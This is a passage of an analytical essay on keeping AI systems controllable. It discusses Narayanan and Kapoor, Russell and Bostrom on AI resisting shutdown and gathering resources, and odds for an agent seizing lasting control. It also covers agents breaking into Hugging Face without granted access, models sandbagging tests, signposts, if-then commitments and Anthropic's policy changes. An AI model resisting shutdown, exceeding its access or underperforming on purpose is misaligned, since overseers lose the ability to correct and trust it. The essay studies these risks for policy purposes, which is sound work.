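Narayanan and Kapoor state the last of these openly. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and they say control is much more tractable if they are right. They regard deception by AI systems as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internals. However, developers can't yet interpret those internals well enough to rule out deception.

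The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence against the arguments in the middle rows of the table. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a system to be shown reliable in less critical settings before anyone grants it access to consequential decisions. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, without anyone granting them access. An engineer could fairly reply that OpenAI had not applied least privilege properly, but then the argument depends, like LeCun's, on engineers keeping their safeguards ahead of what the agents can do.

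Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, which they think needs its own analysis. They say in the 2025 guide that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly. Their policies are easier to accept than their forecast, because many of them, such as early-warning systems, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, would help whether or not AI stays controllable. They treat the release of open models separately, because it would spread defensive tools but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. Someone who doubts their premise about capability can support the other policies without supporting open release.

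### Harm without comprehension

In 1984 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. A submarine crosses the ocean whether or not people call that swimming. Stuart Russell applies the same reasoning to danger in *Human Compatible* (2019). He imagines an expert who has analysed a program and found that it will form and carry out a plan to destroy humanity, much as a chess program forms and carries out a plan to win. Learning that the program is also conscious would not change the expert's prediction.

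In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence by how well it performs and leaves open whether it has any experiences. He argues that systems with very different goals would have reason to do some of the same things, such as gather resources and avoid being switched off, because these help with almost any goal.

On this view, a system is dangerous when it can both carry out harmful actions and reach something worth damaging. A system may be too weak to do harm, or its owners may have cut it off from the target. Access is usually easier to change than capability, so people who find Russell and Bostrom persuasive have good reason to support most of the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

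One objection is that the worst harms may need more than this. A system will gather resources as a means to its goal only if it can predict what they would let it do, and it will avoid shutdown only if it can predict that shutdown would stop it. Making those predictions requires a transition model. Dijkstra's remark therefore gives a reason to ignore consciousness, and perhaps grounding, when judging danger, but it doesn't show that a system could take over a country without a good model of how the country works.

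Suppose a break-in succeeds one time in ten, and the attacker can make 50 independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5 per cent. Now suppose that seizing lasting control takes 20 steps in a row, each with a 90 per cent chance of success. The chance of completing them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, and the first failure may alert people who then prevent a second try. With these odds, an agent with a patchy model of the world could be very dangerous as an intruder but would probably fail to seize lasting control.

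So the objection gives some reassurance about lasting strategic harm from today's agents, but very little about thefts, blackouts and other damage that an attacker can attempt repeatedly. It gives no independent reassurance about later agents, because the theorem of Richens and colleagues implies that, where its assumptions hold, agents that reliably achieve long and varied goals have the transition model the objection says they need. Someone who relies on the objection should therefore track how well agents achieve such goals, and doesn't need to settle whether they understand.

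### Making people answer for what they deploy

In English and American law, someone who keeps a tiger is generally liable for the harm it does, however carefully they kept it, and a court doesn't need to decide what the tiger understood. The same principle can apply to an AI system. Unlike the principled objections to delegation, it allows a company to let a machine make a decision, as long as the company is liable for the result.

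Narayanan and Kapoor give the main responsibility for preventing accidents to the companies that develop and deploy AI, with regulation where the market gives them too little reason to be careful. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo had a cautious safety culture and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think the safety records helped cause these outcomes, which is plausible, but a handful of companies is too few to establish it.

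They also say this has not worked for social media. It is usually clear whose driverless car hit someone, but when a teenager becomes depressed after years on social media, researchers still dispute how far a company's recommendation system contributed. Victims and regulators have to be able to trace harm to a company before they can make it pay, and AI will sometimes make this hard. For instance, a criminal may use one model to gather facts about an employee and another to write a friendly email, then use both results to commit fraud. Neither model would have the context to recognise the crime, and the developers could not easily have known about it.

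Tracing the July attack was comparatively simple because OpenAI had both built and run the agents. But people have to hear about an incident before they can trace it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* uses the July attack to point out limits in the European duty to report incidents. It also cites two incidents that came to light later, one involving RubyGems in May 2026 and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal that June.

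Liability also depends on the company being able to pay. Suppose an accident would cost the public $10 billion, and the company responsible has $1 billion. A precaution costing $20 million would lower the chance of the accident by half a percentage point. On average it would save the public $50 million but the company only $5 million, since the company can't lose more than it has, so the company would have no financial reason to take it. Legislators can respond by requiring insurance or by making the precaution compulsory. No payment would be adequate for deaths on a very large scale, and the threat of a lawsuit can't replace safeguards that prevent them.

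### Giving an assumption a warning sign

Some people will still want to use an argument that assumes models lack understanding, and they may be right to, because a company can't wait for a theory of understanding before deciding how closely to supervise an agent. A company that relies on this assumption can arrange to find out when it fails.

Assumption-based planning is designed for plans whose assumptions might fail. The version that Dewar and three co-authors at RAND published in 1993 includes signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions. Signposts warn that an assumption is failing, shaping actions help it stay true, and hedging actions prepare for its failure. If a developer assumes that its model can't hack, leaving hacking exercises out of the training is a shaping action, and strengthening the sandbox is a hedging action.

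People struggle to work out which assumptions could fail because they tend to extrapolate from the present. To counter this, RAND asked 16 experts to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years. They could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the US Army's role in it should be. Their questions showed which changes they thought could upset the Army's plans. People who are sure that language models can't do original research could try the same exercise. If they would first ask whether AI companies still employ researchers, they could start watching for changes in that employment now.

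A signpost has to be unambiguous and genuine. The RAND planners considered a future in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. They found that no single peacekeeping mission would prove this had happened, so someone had to judge how many missions, and of what kind, would be enough. Their example of a signpost that isn't genuine is a bank robber waving an unloaded gun, which makes him look more dangerous than he is. A model that fails a test on purpose misleads in the opposite direction. They also advise planners to decide who will watch each signpost, which may be an organisation better placed than their own.

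AI companies and governments have adopted a similar idea, called if-then commitments, which Holden Karnofsky explained in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. If a model can do a specified dangerous thing, its developer must have specified safeguards in place. For example, a developer might promise that if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would make sure users could not easily get that help. People who disagree about whether or when models will reach that point can still agree on the promise.

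The "if" has to come early enough for the "then" to take effect. Suppose a measured ability doubles every d months, and let L be the longest possible delay, in months, between passing the signpost and having safeguards in place. Then

signpost level = danger level × 2^(−L/d)

If reviews take place every three months, testing takes one month and the safeguards take four, L is eight months. With a doubling time of four months, that allows two doublings, so the signpost has to be set at a quarter of the dangerous level. A company that set it at the dangerous level could be unprotected for eight months.

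### One argument rewritten

In his July 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan made a reassuring argument that depends on the premise. He said that his and Kapoor's framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improving AI. He is not very worried about that, partly because he thinks AI lacks the quality of internal representation that people use in creative work, though he called this a hypothesis that needs testing. He also has reasons that don't depend on this hypothesis, for instance that a new medicine would still need years of clinical trials.

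He and Kapoor have begun the testing. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026), they and their colleagues took two unpublished AI papers and asked the original authors to write down their main research questions. Agents then had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer them. The original authors reviewed the agents' two papers and unambiguously rejected both. The agents had proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them based on poor or synthetic data, and in one case left more than half the budget unspent.

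Stated loosely, the argument is that AI does not really understand research, so the people in charge of automated research will keep control of it. A company that wanted to rely on this argument could write it as follows, with illustrative numbers and dates.

| Part | Rewritten version |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The company may let agents work on its next models under its own staff's supervision, with no outside inspector |
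| Premise | Agents can't take an open-ended AI research question to an acceptable answer without people |
| Sense of understanding | Robust reasoning: judgement that holds up on an unfamiliar problem. Grounding, aims and accountability play no part |
| First signpost | Expert reviewers, who don't know which papers agents wrote, accept two or more of 20 agent papers |
| Second signpost | An outside estimate can't rule out that the company's models are improving at least twice as fast as in a fixed earlier period |
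| Who measures | A government institute and a university team for the first, an independent evaluator for the second. Both include people who expect the premise to fail |
| Review date | 1 March 2027, then every three months. If a result is missing, the premise counts as failed |
| Preparation now | Build and rehearse a way to halt every research agent |
| Action at either signpost | Agents may not choose research directions or start large training runs without an outside inspector's approval, until the company has a safety case that doesn't use this premise |

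The first signpost needs 20 papers because two rejections are weak evidence. Even if 78 per cent of agents' papers were good enough to accept, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of two rejections in a row. With 20 papers and a threshold of two acceptances, the test would detect a true acceptance rate of 20 per cent about 93 times in 100. If the true rate were only 2 per cent, it would raise a false alarm about 6 times in 100. Hiding the papers' origin from reviewers addresses a weakness that Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their study, where the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred the approach they had taken themselves.

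The second signpost is there because the conclusion could turn out false even if the premise stays true. A company might speed up enormously by automating only the work whose results a program can check, without ever producing an agent with good judgement. Kapoor and Narayanan think such automation will not lead to explosive progress, but say they plan to follow it closely.

Anthropic has already reached the second signpost, because METR's November estimate of the company's speed-up can't rule out a factor of two. Under the rewritten argument, agents at Anthropic would now need an outside inspector's approval, even if reviewers kept rejecting every paper an agent wrote. A defender could object that twice the earlier pace is far from runaway progress and that the signpost should be set at a factor of five. That is reasonable to debate, but the company should do so before it sees the measurement.

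### When a company moves its own signposts

The main objection is that people ignore signposts or redefine them once they become burdensome. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest case. Earlier versions tied required safeguards to AI Safety Levels, which a model reached as it became more capable. In early 2026 the company replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0, and Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the changes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

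The new policy replaced the fixed levels with a requirement to make a strong argument that the risks are under control. Anthropic withdrew its promise not to release models that might be unsafe, except while it has a significant lead over its competitors. It also dropped cyber operations from the list of dangers the policy covers and removed the checkpoints tied to training compute. Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. He writes that a company can always convince itself if the release is important enough to it.

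Anthropic's defence is that the world might end up less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones continued. This is a serious point, but it justifies changing what a company does when a model crosses a threshold, not changing the threshold itself. A company could at least inform the public by keeping its threshold, announcing that a model had crossed it, and saying that it was going ahead because its competitors were.

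Version 3.0 also added some useful requirements. Anthropic must now publish a risk report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to the risk others already create, its board and a separate trust must approve the report. Karnofsky, who explained the changes for Anthropic, thinks it helps that the reports can't block a release, because the people writing them then have less reason to play down the danger. He may be right about candour, but it also means that Anthropic doesn't have to act on what the reports find.

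Whether AI has reached a threshold can also depend on the period its speed-up is measured against. The new policy's threshold for automated research is AI that could make two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace in one year. METR measured Anthropic's speed-up against a later period, when progress was already faster, so the current pace is probably a larger multiple of the 2018–2024 pace than of METR's baseline. The rewritten argument uses an earlier period fixed in advance because changing the baseline can bring the threshold nearer or push it further away.

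Companies could make such changes harder by agreeing that a revised threshold applies only to models whose training starts after the revision. They could also let someone else make the final judgement, but it isn't obvious who. Mowshowitz does not trust OpenAI, Google, Meta or xAI to judge their own arguments, but he also worries that a government with an arbitrary veto over releases could use it as leverage for other purposes. He says nobody has yet found a process that people can trust.

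The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on voluntary commitments alone, but a weaker reason to give up written signposts, because Mowshowitz could compare two versions of the policy and list what Anthropic had removed. If Anthropic had said only that its models did not understand enough to be dangerous, it could have changed what it meant by "understand", and he would have had no earlier text to hold it to.
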